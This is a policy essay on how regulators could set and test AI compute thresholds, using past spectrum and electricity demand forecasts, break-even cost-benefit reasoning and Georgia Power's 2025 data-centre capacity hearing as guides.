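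A reasonable objection to judging the forecast by traffic is that carriers short of spectrum will raise prices and cap usage, which keeps traffic below what people would have liked. The economist George Ford made this point, and Mehta and Musey accept that true demand is always higher than measured traffic. But they reply that carriers brought back unlimited data plans in 2013 while leaving licensed spectrum idle, which would be surprising in a shortage.

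The policy argument continued. Brattle's *More Than 350 MHz of Additional Licensed Spectrum Needed*, a follow-up prepared for CTIA, updated the FCC's forecast and projected a new shortage by 2019.

### The ITU's estimate for 2020

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, estimated that mobile networks would need between 1,340 and 1,960 MHz of spectrum in total by 2020. It made the estimate to prepare for a 2015 conference on which frequencies to open to these networks.

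Most of the traffic forecasts behind the ITU's *Future spectrum requirements estimate for terrestrial IMT* (2013) ended in 2015. The ITU fitted one quadratic curve to the highest and another to the lowest, extended both to 2020, and got growth of 25-fold to 100-fold over 2010. Cubic curves would have given 40-fold to 170-fold, and fourth-order curves 80-fold to 240-fold. For its low and high cases, the ITU chose 44-fold and 80-fold, about a quarter and three quarters of the way along the quadratic range. The only forecast that reached 2020 predicted 33-fold growth, which is below the ITU's low case.

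Rival users of the airwaves disputed the result. *Crystal ball, tea leaves or maths* (2014), a paper from the European Broadcasting Union, argued that errors in the ITU's report had led it to greatly overestimate the requirement. Broadcasters had a motive to object because they stood to lose frequencies to mobile networks, but a simpler check also suggested that the estimate was too high. Farrar calculated, as Mehta and Musey report, that the ITU's forecasts implied typical demand per square kilometre in 2020 would be 100 times the demand around the stadium during the 2014 Super Bowl.

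An older ITU exercise suggests that the error arose in converting traffic forecasts into estimates of spectrum needs. The agency's 2005 traffic forecasts turned out too low. Yet in Via Satellite's *LS Telcom Analyst Disputes ITU Spectrum Predictions* (2014), the consultancy LS Telcom estimated that governments had licensed at most half the spectrum the ITU had predicted for 2015. Operators may well have wanted more spectrum, but they were carrying more data than the ITU had expected on far less spectrum than it had predicted they would need.

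Nobody can score the 2020 estimate as precisely as an electricity forecast, because no instrument measures how much spectrum a network needs. Most countries now have about 1 GHz (1,000 MHz) of mid-band spectrum identified for mobile use. A newer forecast from GSMA, the operators' trade body, predicts an average need of 2 to 3 GHz (*6G mobile networks will need up to three times today's spectrum*). These figures cover only mid-band spectrum, so they aren't directly comparable with the ITU's totals.

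In 2013 the British regulator Ofcom released a consultant's forecast that implied demand of 10 petabytes per square kilometre by 2020. After criticism, the final version gave 10 terabytes, a thousandth as much. Mehta and Musey write that Ofcom did not explain the change and planned no further work on the report, since it had "served its purpose".

### What the errors have in common

Most of these planners extended a recent trend, and several extended it past a point where it had changed. The record doesn't support having regulators mark down every forecast of rapid growth. The ITU's 2005 traffic forecasts were too low, and so were the FCC's for 2013. NorthWestern's energy sales grew twice as fast as it had forecast. Extrapolation misses both slowdowns and accelerations, and AI forecasters have recently predicted too little, as they did for how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

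Better curve-fitting could not have helped much at the time either. Mondaq's *Evolution of prices for mobile spectrum and possible explanations* describes research in which an S-shaped curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, fitted mobile data use in developed countries better than an exponential curve. Analysys Mason's *Navigating data traffic* reports that growth in mobile traffic has slowed almost everywhere since 2020. But the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so the data available in 2010 could not have shown when growth would slow. The same is true of data on AI training compute now.

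The forecasts also depended on one another. About three quarters of the western utilities took economic and population forecasts from outside, and most utilities expected the usual quick recovery from recession. In telecom, Cisco listed the ITU and CTIA among its sources, the ITU used Cisco's forecasts, and CTIA cited both to argue that a crisis was coming. The FCC averaged forecasts, but averaging cancels only the errors that forecasts don't share. The FCC said its demand projections were based partly on a period when carriers sold unlimited data.

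Forecasts that share assumptions can still disagree. The same recession hit all 12 utilities, but their forecasts ranged from 2% too low to 19% too high. The FCC's three sources disagreed by a factor of two. Neither agreement nor disagreement shows how independent forecasts are, so a regulator has to look at their inputs. This also applies to the two forecasts of the number of AI models, which both use Epoch AI's database.

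Self-interest may explain the rest. Cisco sells equipment that carriers need when they expand onto new spectrum. Mehta and Musey checked seven of its forecasts against later figures and found 19 overestimates and ten underestimates, with the overestimates larger on average. In February 2012 Cisco predicted that mobile traffic in Western Europe would reach 366 petabytes that December. A year later it put that month's traffic at 181 petabytes. Among the forecasts the ITU had collected, the two highest came from equipment makers and the two lowest from research firms.

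But about a third of Cisco's errors went the other way, and some forecasters with less to gain made similar mistakes. The city-owned utilities of Los Angeles and Seattle have no shareholders to profit from new plants, yet they overestimated energy use by 6% and 5%, about as much as the investor-owned PacifiCorp. Which forecast benefits a company also depends on how the regulator will use it. A utility gains from a low sales forecast in a rate case, but from a high one in a long-range plan, where it justifies building plants on which the utility can earn a return. An AI developer is in a similar position, since high capability forecasts attract investors and low ones may help it argue for lighter rules.

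### Where AI is different

Electricity meters record what customers used, so errors in demand forecasts eventually become clear. Forecasts of training compute can be checked in much the same way if the law defines the measure and requires developers to report it. Forecasts of capability can't be checked this way, because tests stop distinguishing between models, evaluators disagree about what the results mean, and developers keep some of the evidence private. In this respect AI capability is more like the need for spectrum, which people inferred from traffic using a series of assumptions.

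AI regulators can still score old forecasts, as telecom and utility regulators could, but they have to fix the terms beforehand. The FCC published its forecast as multiples without a total in petabytes, so five years later each side could choose the figures that suited it. A forecast of "models above 10^26 FLOP by January 2028" needs an agreed rule for counting models and a named source for the final count. Forecasters should also publish their calculations, because Carvallo and colleagues could not have reproduced any of the 12 utilities' original forecasts from the published documents.

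Regulators can often correct a wrong price by ordering a refund or lowering later bills, but they cannot reverse deaths from a biological weapon. AI thresholds are therefore better compared with telecom and electricity decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a nuclear plant that is later abandoned, or assigning spectrum. Regulators have historically needed six to 13 years to move spectrum to a new use, and it is hard to take back from a licence holder who has built a network on it. For such decisions, Mehta and Musey recommend getting better data before making long-term commitments and preferring choices that can be undone.

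Only half of that advice transfers easily to AI. A regulator can write a threshold that is easy to change, and can say in advance what will happen if growth follows the low or the high forecast, which the western utilities generally failed to do. Waiting for better data is more doubtful, because a utility that waited too long to build could often buy power from a neighbour, at a price, while a regulator that waits too long to cover a dangerous model may have no such fallback.

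AI training compute is also growing much faster than electricity use or mobile data did. Mobile data, which the FCC expected to double annually, is the closer match. Under Epoch AI's median projection, the largest training run would grow tenfold before a utility on a two- or three-year planning cycle revised its forecast. The worst of the 12 utilities overestimated total energy use by 19% over several years, while plausible forecasts of AI compute can differ twelvefold after four years.

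Utilities are few and can't leave their service areas, so a commission can follow the same company's forecasts for decades. AI has no comparable history, and a developer that matters in 2028 may not have trained a large model yet. But forecasts of AI models or training compute can get a first serious test within a year, whereas it took about ten years to learn how far off the utility plans of 2005 were. Regulators who collect the data can quickly learn which forecasters to trust.

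AI developers also have more control over what they forecast than utilities or mobile carriers do. An electric utility can encourage people to save energy, but it can't stop a recession from closing factories. Mobile carriers had more influence because they set the price of data. Mehta and Musey attribute the 2013 surge in traffic to the return of unlimited plans, and the FCC had warned that new pricing could upset its projections. A frontier developer decides how large its next training run will be, when to start it and whether to release the result. Its forecast for next year is partly a plan, so a regulator can ask to see its chip orders and construction schedule instead of arguing about the trend.

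A developer can also respond to the threshold itself, whereas households don't use less electricity to stay under a utility's forecast. A company that would take on legal duties at 10^26 FLOP might stop a training run just short of it, or use the computation for inference instead. The two studies from spring 2025 extrapolated from data that predate the California, New York and Illinois laws, so they can't show how developers will respond to those laws.

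## The cost of setting a threshold too high or too low

Nobody can forecast exactly where dangerous capability begins, so every threshold will be somewhat wrong. A threshold that is too low covers models that pose no serious danger (over-coverage), and one that is too high misses some dangerous models (under-coverage). The median forecast is as likely to be too high as too low, so using it as the threshold makes sense only if the two errors are about equally harmful, which they rarely are.

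When a threshold covers too many models, developers bear most of the cost, because they write reports and pay for tests that turn out to be unnecessary. Much of this cost is fixed, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. A duty costing $5 million would take 1% of annual revenue at a company with $500 million in sales and 50% at one with $10 million. Bommasani and colleagues warn that burdensome requirements can unfairly protect established companies for this reason. Customers also lose if useful products arrive late, and the regulator's staff spend time on harmless models that they could have spent on dangerous ones.

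Under-coverage mostly hurts people who had no part in the decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, so developers may have too little incentive to prevent them. Some of these errors are also permanent. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has released them for anyone to download. By contrast, a utility that overbuilds is left with an expensive idle plant but at least knows what it has lost.

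### The break-even rule

A duty is worth imposing when the harm it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the harm the duty would avert if it is, and C the cost of the duty. The condition is p × H > C, or

p > C ÷ H.

The ratio on the right is the break-even probability. American agencies use a version of this calculation when they can't quantify a rule's benefits. *The Limits of Quantification* (Sunstein, 2014) describes it as asking how high the benefits would have to be to justify the rule. The Food and Drug Administration used this approach in 2015 for a rule on preventing contamination in food facilities, according to *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Outbreaks are too sporadic to predict, so the agency calculated how effective the rule would need to be to cover its costs.

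The same condition determines where a threshold should sit within a range of forecasts. If a regulator lowers a compute threshold in small steps, each step brings in another group of models. A step is worth taking if the probability that danger begins at or below that level is greater than C ÷ H, the duty's cost divided by the harm it would avert. If the harm averted would be ten times the cost, the regulator should keep lowering the threshold until there is only a 10% chance that danger begins lower still. The median forecast is the right stopping point only when the harm averted is twice the cost.

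### An invented example

Suppose one expert puts the probability that a new class of models is dangerous at 1%, and another puts it at 10%. They agree that oversight would avert $200 million in harm if the danger is real. The regulator is considering three duties. All the figures are invented.

| Duty | Cost | Break-even probability | Worth it at 1%? | Worth it at 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | $0.2 million | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
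| Outside testing | $5 million | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Licensing | $50 million | 25% | No | No |

The experts' tenfold disagreement matters only for outside testing. The first expert's forecast implies an expected harm of $2 million and the second's implies $20 million, so both would accept any duty that costs less than $2 million and reject any that costs more than $20 million. A regulator should therefore ask whether a disagreement changes the decision before spending months trying to resolve it. Even for outside testing, the regulator only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 2.5%.

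If crossing a threshold triggers all the heavy obligations at once, the choice of threshold depends entirely on the disputed forecast. With graded duties, the first threshold can trigger only reporting. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on that duty, and argue instead about a higher threshold that fewer companies will cross. The American state laws already work roughly this way, with lighter duties for all frontier developers and heavier ones for the largest.

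*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar scale for outside audits. It has four levels, and at each higher level auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word. The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and says the leading developers should reach the second soon. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

The example overstates the value of reporting by assuming that all three duties would avert the same $200 million. A report prevents harm only if someone reads it and acts on it. If reporting averted just $10 million, its break-even probability would rise to 2%, and the experts would disagree about the reporting duty too. For both experts to support it, a $0.2 million reporting duty would have to avert at least $20 million, a tenth of the total.

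### The case for narrow coverage

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises the state's SB 53 for requiring disclosure and incident reports instead of approval before release, because this leaves companies room to experiment while the state learns which risks are real. But it also warns that the reports could become a formality. Large developers must file quarterly summaries of their internal assessments of catastrophic risk even when nothing has changed, and if officials don't analyse these filings, they may miss the few that matter.

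Bommasani and colleagues expect reporting to be cheap for companies, since they already produce much of the information for their own use and have to report incidents only when they occur. That is plausible for a handful of frontier developers, but the government's costs can be higher. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports, although they think the benefits will probably far exceed this.

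Cheap duties also tend to grow. If ten states each imposed a separate $0.2 million reporting duty, the total cost would be $2 million and the break-even probability would be 1%, the highest probability the more sceptical expert will accept. Reason Foundation also fears that if disclosure produces only paperwork, legislators will turn to stricter regulation. Brundage and colleagues already want to go further than disclosure, arguing that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier companies because many important details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them.

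They may be right, but a duty to accept audits should pass the break-even test on its own. The regulator should compare the extra cost with the extra harm averted. If reporting already averts $20 million in harm, replacing it with the $5 million testing duty costs another $4.8 million and averts another $180 million, so the break-even probability is about 2.7%. Applying the test to each addition won't stop a determined legislature from expanding the rules, but it does prevent legislators from using the low cost of the first duty to justify the next one.

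### When the harm is disputed too

Experts who can't agree on a probability are unlikely to agree on the size of the harm, and applying the rule requires both. A regulator can partly work around this by calculating how much harm a duty would have to avert to justify its cost. The $5 million testing duty would have to avert $500 million in harm at a probability of 1%, or $50 million at 10%.

Those figures can be compared with the value regulators place on preventing deaths. Sunstein explains that American agencies valued a "statistical life" at about $9 million in 2014, based on evidence that people will pay around $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. At that rate, preventing 50 deaths, roughly the minimum for a catastrophe under California's definition, is worth $450 million. The sceptical expert would therefore reject the testing duty even if it were certain to prevent such an event.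 The other expert would accept it if it had at least a one-in-nine chance of preventing one.

Agencies sometimes avoid break-even analysis. In 2014 the Department of Transportation required rear-view cameras in new vehicles, at a projected cost of $546 million to $620 million, against quantified benefits of $265 million to $396 million. It justified the rule partly by unquantified benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of having killed their own child. For the rule to break even, those benefits had to be worth between $150 million and $355 million, but Sunstein notes that the department did no formal analysis of this kind.

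Leaving a benefit out of a cost-benefit analysis because it is uncertain has the same effect as valuing it at zero. The Regulatory Review cites a study of education regulations in which 71% of the official analyses gave a dollar value for costs and only 4% gave one for benefits. Legal Planet's *Is this the end of cost benefit analysis* (2026) recommends giving a range of estimates instead of dropping the uncertain ones. Sunstein concedes that if nobody can defend even a range, an agency can only say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be worthwhile. Critics can then dispute those conditions.

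### Tiny chances of vast harm

The rule works badly when the possible harm is enormous. A $5 million duty that might avert a $10 trillion disaster breaks even at a probability of one in two million, and the $50 million licensing duty breaks even at one in 200,000. No expert can reliably tell one in two million from one in 200 million, so the rule would approve almost any duty that someone could connect to a large enough disaster. People also judge such risks poorly. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that when a risk arouses strong emotions, people's concern hardly changes even if the probability changes a great deal.

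Regulators can partly address this by counting only the harm that the particular duty would avert. If the danger is real, a transparency report might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the $10 trillion disaster, which makes H $10 million. At the sceptic's 1% probability that the danger is real, the expected benefit is $100,000, half the cost of the reporting duty. The one-in-a-million figure is also a guess, but anyone who proposes it has to explain how a report would lead someone to stop the disaster, and other people can examine that explanation.

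Opponents of a duty can make the same kind of argument, since a licensing delay might have a tiny chance of holding back an immensely valuable medicine. When both sides multiply guessed probabilities by stakes in the trillions, the calculation no longer helps regulators choose a threshold.

In *Uncertainty*, Farber (2012) looks for a middle way between ordinary risk assessment and the precautionary principle, using mathematical tools that don't require precise probabilities. One tool splits the weight between the worst and best plausible cases. In the invented example, the testing duty passes if the regulator gives the 10% estimate at least one-sixth of the weight. Choosing the weight is partly a judgement about how cautious to be, and officials can make that choice openly.

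None of this is a reason to dismiss a probability of 1%. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. The difficulty arises with probabilities so small that no evidence could distinguish them from much smaller ones.

### Waiting for better evidence

Bengio and colleagues call the choice between acting early and waiting an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Their report deliberately makes no policy recommendations. Its evidence stops before December 2025, so it omits almost all of the acceleration that METR later measured at Anthropic.

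In the invented example, the midpoint of the two experts' estimates is 5.5%, which makes the expected harm $11 million. Suppose a year of research would establish for certain whether the danger is real. Imposing the testing duty now costs $5 million. Waiting a year and imposing it only if the danger is real has an expected cost of 5.5% of that, or about $0.3 million. Waiting therefore saves about $4.7 million in expected testing costs, so it is the better choice unless more than about 43% of the expected harm would occur during that year.

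This case for waiting is reasonable if companies pay the whole $5 million at the start, but a duty that is easy to cancel needs much less evidence to justify it. If the duty costs $1 million a year for five years and the regulator can cancel it after the first year, acting now puts only $1 million at risk. Acting now is then the better choice if more than about 9% of the harm would occur in that first year.

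Waiting for more research helps only if the research gets done. Developers hold much of the relevant information, and waiting does not make them share it. This is the best argument for starting with reporting duties even when the danger is doubtful, because the reports can help settle the dispute. Bommasani and colleagues recommend rules that generate evidence in this way, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, also calls for policymakers to set up this kind of reporting.

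Bommasani and colleagues use the early internet to illustrate the harm of waiting too long. Researchers had warned about weak security for years before 1988, when a graduate student's program spread out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. Policymakers responded to individual incidents, and the underlying weaknesses became harder to fix as more people depended on the network. The warning is fair, but nobody knows how much strict early security rules would have slowed the internet's growth.

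The Stern Review, a British government study of climate change, estimated that inaction would cost at least 5% of global GDP a year and perhaps 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. If the cuts averted all of that loss, they would break even when the probability of the loss was 20% on the low estimate, or 5% on the high one. No comparable estimate exists for AI, and climate economists had decades of physical measurements to work from.

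A short delay is another way to gather evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, after a preview limited to "trusted partners" at the US government's request. According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the purpose was to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. Anthropic has since put off training its next frontier model until January. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that the company also asked Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help to improve future ones. Pauses of this length are easy to end and far less burdensome than a licensing system, but they produce evidence only if evaluators have access to the models and have decided beforehand what to test.

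## Testing forecasts with opposing experts

AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own models, so a regulator who hears only from them can't easily tell a careful forecast from a self-serving one. Utility commissions face the same problem, because a utility knows more about its customers and plans than anyone else does. They deal with it mainly through contested hearings, where people who doubt the company's forecast can inspect its workings, question the people who made it under oath and present a forecast of their own. The commission must then base its decision on the evidence from the hearing.

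Georgia held such a hearing in 2025 over electricity demand from data centres. Georgia Power, the state's largest electricity company, wanted to add almost 10,000 megawatts of capacity, the biggest expansion in its history. Experts working for the state regulator thought much of the demand might never arrive. As with AI, forecasters had little history to draw on, a few large companies would determine the outcome, and much of the data was confidential.

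### What each step can expose

A hearing begins with written testimony, in which each side's experts answer a list of questions. They must commit to a number and show how they reached it. Georgia Power applied for approval on 30 July and filed its updated forecast on 17 September, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission's *Order Adopting Stipulation and Granting Certification of Capacity*. Part of the forecast extended past trends among existing customers, and the rest came from a model of large new projects, most of them data centres.

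Roughly speaking, the model multiplied each project's announced demand by the chances that the project would choose Georgia, sign with Georgia Power and start operating, and then by the share of that demand the project would really use. With invented figures, a 500 MW project with chances of 100%, 60% and 90%, using 80% of its announced demand, adds 500 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 216 MW to the forecast. If the chance of choosing Georgia is really 50%, the project adds 108 MW.

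Opponents then send the company written questions, called data requests, which it must answer. These work well for finding mistakes that no reader of the testimony could spot. The commission's Public Interest Advocacy Staff, who argue before the commissioners as a separate party, used them to compare the model with signed contracts. Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025), in *Direct Testimony and Exhibits*, reported for the staff that seven data centres had build-up schedules that differed from their contracts. Another had only half its load under contract, and one had cut its contracted load by about a third. These were plain errors, but correcting them lowered the forecast by at most about 220 MW in any year, less than 1% of the total.

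Larger disagreements are usually about the assumptions, which an opponent can test only with the model itself. Commissions can give outside experts access under a confidentiality order, which lets them run the model but not publish its contents. In earlier testimony under the same title, from a May 2025 case about Georgia Power's long-range plan, Trokey, Drugan and Pol (2025) complained that the company had reported only two points in the model's range of results and had not varied the underlying assumptions. By November the staff themselves were varying the assumptions, but they still lacked one piece of the company's software and had to approximate what it did.

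The company can answer its critics in rebuttal testimony, where it may show that a critic has misread the model or concede a point. In May the staff called the success probabilities in Georgia Power's model subjective. In its rebuttal, Georgia Power introduced a system for scoring the chance that a project would sign a contract, and lowered its expectations for data-centre developers with no tenants. Both changes reduced the next forecast of large projects.

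Cross-examination, in which opponents question witnesses live and under oath, is more useful for finding out what a witness won't promise than for checking arithmetic. At the October hearing, Georgia Power's witnesses faced repeated questions about whether existing customers would have to pay for power plants if the data centres never came. According to the staff, the company either gave no explicit commitment or objected to the question.

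Finally, the commission closes the record and decides on the evidence in it. This prevents a party from winning with a private study that nobody else has examined, and it gives a court a fixed record to review. It also keeps out new evidence. Two days before the Georgia decision, two nonprofit groups asked the commission to make the company supplement the record and answer further questions. The commission refused because it considered the record complete. Its chairman granted the groups a hearing on whether they could see certain trade secrets, but the commissioners decided the case that same day.

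### Georgia Power against the regulator's staff

The company and the staff expected the following summer peaks in 2031, compared with a forecast peak of 17,288 MW in 2025.

| Forecast | Summer peak, 2031 | Growth from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia Power | 26,979 MW | 56% |
| Staff, with adjusted assumptions | 24,237 MW | 40% |
| Staff, signed contracts only | 22,473 MW | 30% |

Georgia Power assumed that a project was certain to choose Georgia if it owned a site there or had an option to buy one, and gave projects with no site a 50% chance. The staff cut the chance to 50% for projects with only an option and 25% for those with no site. The company also generally expected data centres to use a larger share of their announced demand than factories would. The staff set the same share for every industry, because the data centres already operating had used a smaller share than the factories.

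The model's record supported the staff's position. Trokey and colleagues calculated that the company's 2023 forecast of large projects' demand in 2025 was about five and a half times the actual figure. Its February 2025 forecast was 84% too high, and the one it completed that August was 16% too high. Only four large data centres were operating, and the staff measured demand at the end of July, so some of the missing load may have been late. But every forecast was too high, and 33 of the 135 data-centre projects that had entered the company's list had already left it.

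The staff preferred the contracts-only figure because they wanted the company to wait for signatures before spending money. They were not predicting that no more data centres would sign. They worried that once the commission had approved a power plant, it would have little power to refuse the cost later just because nobody needed the electricity. Waiting would have cut the cost of the new capacity by about $17.5 billion. So the two sides disagreed about who should bear the risk as well as about probabilities, and better data could have settled only the disagreement about probabilities.

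AJC's *Analysts warn Georgia Power bills will rise* (2025) reported in late November that staff analysts thought monthly household bills could rise by $20. On 10 December, four weeks after filing their testimony, the staff signed a settlement that approved all 9,885 MW. In return, Georgia Power guaranteed that, from 2029 to 2031, revenue from large customers would keep a typical household's monthly bill at least $8.50 lower than it would otherwise be, even if the demand did not appear. The hearing on the staff's evidence opened the same day, and Trokey testified in favour of the deal. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *PSC Staff reverses course on data center concerns* (2025) called the staff's change of position a "stunning reversal".

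The commissioners adopted the settlement 5–0 on 19 December without deciding which forecast was more accurate. The opposing testimony changed who would pay for an error, but not how much the company could build. That change was worth at least $306 per typical household over the three years, but some of the gas plants should run for at least 45 years, as Peter Hubbard, who joined the commission in January, pointed out in AJC's *Georgia regulators won’t revisit approval of new power plants for data centers* (2026). The Georgia Public Service Commission said in its press release, *Georgia PSC Commissioners Approve Agreement for New Power Infrastructure* (2025), that it would have "ample time" to alter or reverse its approvals if contracts did not follow. That is hard to reconcile with the staff's November warning about how little the commission could do after approval.

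Two of the five commissioners who voted had just lost their seats. Environmental groups had asked the chairman to delay the decision until 20 January, when the two commissioners' successors would be in office. He refused, although the legal deadline was 16 March. In February the new commission voted three to two, along party lines, not to reconsider, and the opponents went to court in March. *Georgia Democrats take PSC majority, setting up power bill fights* (Swartz, 2026) reported that voters in November 2026 gave the Democrats a majority from January.

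Demand has since moved in the company's favour, at least on paper. In July 2026, executives at its parent, Southern Company, said customers had already claimed more than all the new capacity (Swartz, 2026, *Southern Company’s data center pipeline keeps filling up*). A week earlier, OpenAI announced plans for a data centre near Savannah that will need 3,200 MW. If the contracts hold, they resolve the staff's main worry, but they don't show that data centres will use all the power they sign up for, and 2031 is still years away. The OpenAI contract also includes 1,000 MW of flexibility to reduce demand at peak times (Lutz, 2026, *Southern Co. contracted large load rises to 17 GW*). The staff had criticised Georgia Power for leaving that kind of flexibility out of its forecast.

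### Who pays for the opposition

The Georgia staff could challenge the company because they had specialists. Trokey ran the commission's electricity section, and Drugan and Pol came from a consulting firm. Georgia Power had to pay $475,131 for the commission to consider its applications. By some estimates the expansion could cost $60 billion, so the fee was less than a thousandth of 1% of that amount.

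Many American states also have a public advocate, an office that represents households in utility cases. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2014), in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, found that commissions allowed utilities lower returns on shareholders' capital where such an office existed. Even a small effect can pay for the office many times over, since a tenth of a percentage point on $10 billion of capital is $10 million a year. The study shows that advocates have influence, but it does not show that they make forecasts more accurate. They have a reason to argue for low returns whatever the evidence.

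Outside groups in California can also claim their costs if taking part would otherwise cause them significant financial hardship and if they contributed substantially to the commission's decision. The utility pays the award and recovers it from customers. But the money arrives only after the case, so a group needs savings to begin. An expert whom the commission wrongly ignored may get nothing.

The state also has a separate forecaster, the California Energy Commission, which doesn't set prices. It collects data and forecasts from the utilities but draws its own conclusions, discusses its methods in public workshops and publishes its own forecast of demand. The price regulator and the grid operator both use that forecast in their planning. In Georgia, by contrast, the staff started from the company's model and argued for changes. An AI regulator would do better to copy California here, since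 whoever supplies the starting number has an advantage. But when everyone plans from one official forecast, any error in it affects all their plans, so outsiders still need the means to challenge it.

### When hired experts take sides

Lawyers choose experts who agree with their clients, and cross-examination gives those experts little reason to admit doubt. A regulator may get two extreme forecasts without learning what a neutral specialist would think. Several institutions have tried to make the process less adversarial while still letting experts disagree.

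Australian courts and tribunals often take evidence from opposing experts together, a practice nicknamed "hot tubbing". The experts usually meet beforehand without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, where they differ and why. At the hearing they sit side by side, answer the same questions and can question each other. When Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal evaluated the method in 2005, its members mostly found that it made experts easier to compare. The legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that enthusiasm for the practice exceeds the evidence for it, and the members' approval doesn't prove that their decisions became more accurate. The discussion may also favour confident experts over correct ones. But the joint statement alone would have been valuable in Georgia, because it would have separated the dispute about land options from the one about who should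 carry the risk.

In the 1980s, one study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and another for the electricity industry estimated earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States, and their results differed widely for many sites. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) attributed much of the disagreement to how the teams had gathered and combined expert opinions, rather than to geology.

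The committee's remedy was to give people separate roles. Some experts act as proponents and argue for a particular model. Others act as evaluators and must weigh all the models without favouring their own. The people who combine the results take responsibility for the final distribution, and peer reviewers follow the work from the start instead of reading a finished report. In the more demanding versions, workshops cover the data, then the competing models, then the preliminary results. The aim is to represent the range of views that informed specialists would hold after studying the evidence, so the experts don't have to agree. The industry's research institute and two federal agencies used this process to develop a joint model of earthquake sources for the same region, which they published in 2012.

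SSHAC studies can take years, which is acceptable for earthquakes but too slow for AI. But separating advocates from evaluators takes no extra time. A regulator could let developers and their critics argue for their own forecasts while a small panel with no stake in the threshold writes the probability distribution.

Neither method guarantees that the experts will move closer together, as an experiment on AI risk showed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group consisted of AI risk specialists, and the sceptics were mainly "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups read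 and discussed each other's arguments, then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

At the end, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics, and neither side had moved much. One of the best questions the researchers found was expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point. The researchers found little sign that the groups had misunderstood each other or expected very different things in the next few years. The groups disagreed about the longer term and about how much evidence an unfamiliar danger requires.

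This is more encouraging for regulators than it looks, because a threshold hearing needs estimates for the next two or three years, not for 2100. The participants were closer together on that shorter period, and events can soon prove their estimates wrong. The institute later scored forecasts from a separate tournament it ran in 2022. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute has also set up a standing panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress, so it can score their forecasts over time.

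### Delay and secrecy

The Georgia case took 142 days from application to decision. Under Epoch AI's median projection, the largest AI training run would grow by about 80% in that time. Keeping the existing threshold in force until the hearing ends would prevent a gap in oversight, but it would give anyone who prefers that threshold a reason to prolong the case, so the regulator also needs a firm deadline. The Georgia case shows the risk of rushing, too. The commission refused a one-month postponement even though it had almost three months to spare, and the groups that wanted to see the trade secrets never got an answer in time to use it.

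Secrecy did more damage there than delay. GPB News' *PSC staff tells commission Georgia Power's request for new capacity could cost* noted that the company could keep its forecasting methods as trade secrets. The public version of the staff's testimony blacks out even the share of growth that would come from data centres. Sanders (2026) reported in *Democrats win more statewide Georgia elections after 20-year wait* that the later OpenAI contract was released with heavy redactions. Meanwhile, Georgia Power advertised a benefit of $15 a month to customers, who could not check it.

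AI developers have stronger reasons for secrecy than a utility does, because details of a training method could help competitors or attackers. That is a reason to limit who sees the evidence, but not to let a company rely on evidence that no opponent sees. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A hearing could apply the same rules to experts. METR's work at Anthropic shows that such access is possible, although Anthropic decided what the public could read.

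### A hearing for an AI threshold

The regulator's own forecasting staff should start by publishing a draft forecast and the code behind it. Developers with models near or above the threshold would respond, as would smaller developers that a lower threshold might cover. A public advocate would represent the people whom a dangerous model could harm. Independent forecasters and evaluators should be able to claim their costs, partly in advance, from a fee on the largest developers. A panel with no stake in the result would write up the range of forecasts.

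Developers would report the training compute of every model above a tenth of the threshold, including unreleased ones. They would also disclose any planned training runs, chip orders and dangerous-capability test results for the next two years' models. Compute totals for released models could be public. Plans and test results would go only to the regulator and to approved experts for the other parties, and no developer's employees would see a competitor's material. A company could not support its forecast with evidence that it refused to let any opposing expert examine.

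Every forecaster would answer the same questions before seeing the others' answers, giving a median and a 90% range. Three examples:

| Question | What settles it |
|---|---|
| How many models will exceed 10^26 FLOP on 1 January 2028? | Developers' reports, counted by the legal definition |
| How much compute will the largest training run finished in 2027 use? | The same reports |
| What is the least training compute with which any model will pass a named cyberattack test by the end of 2027? | A test the regulator runs, with rules fixed in advance |

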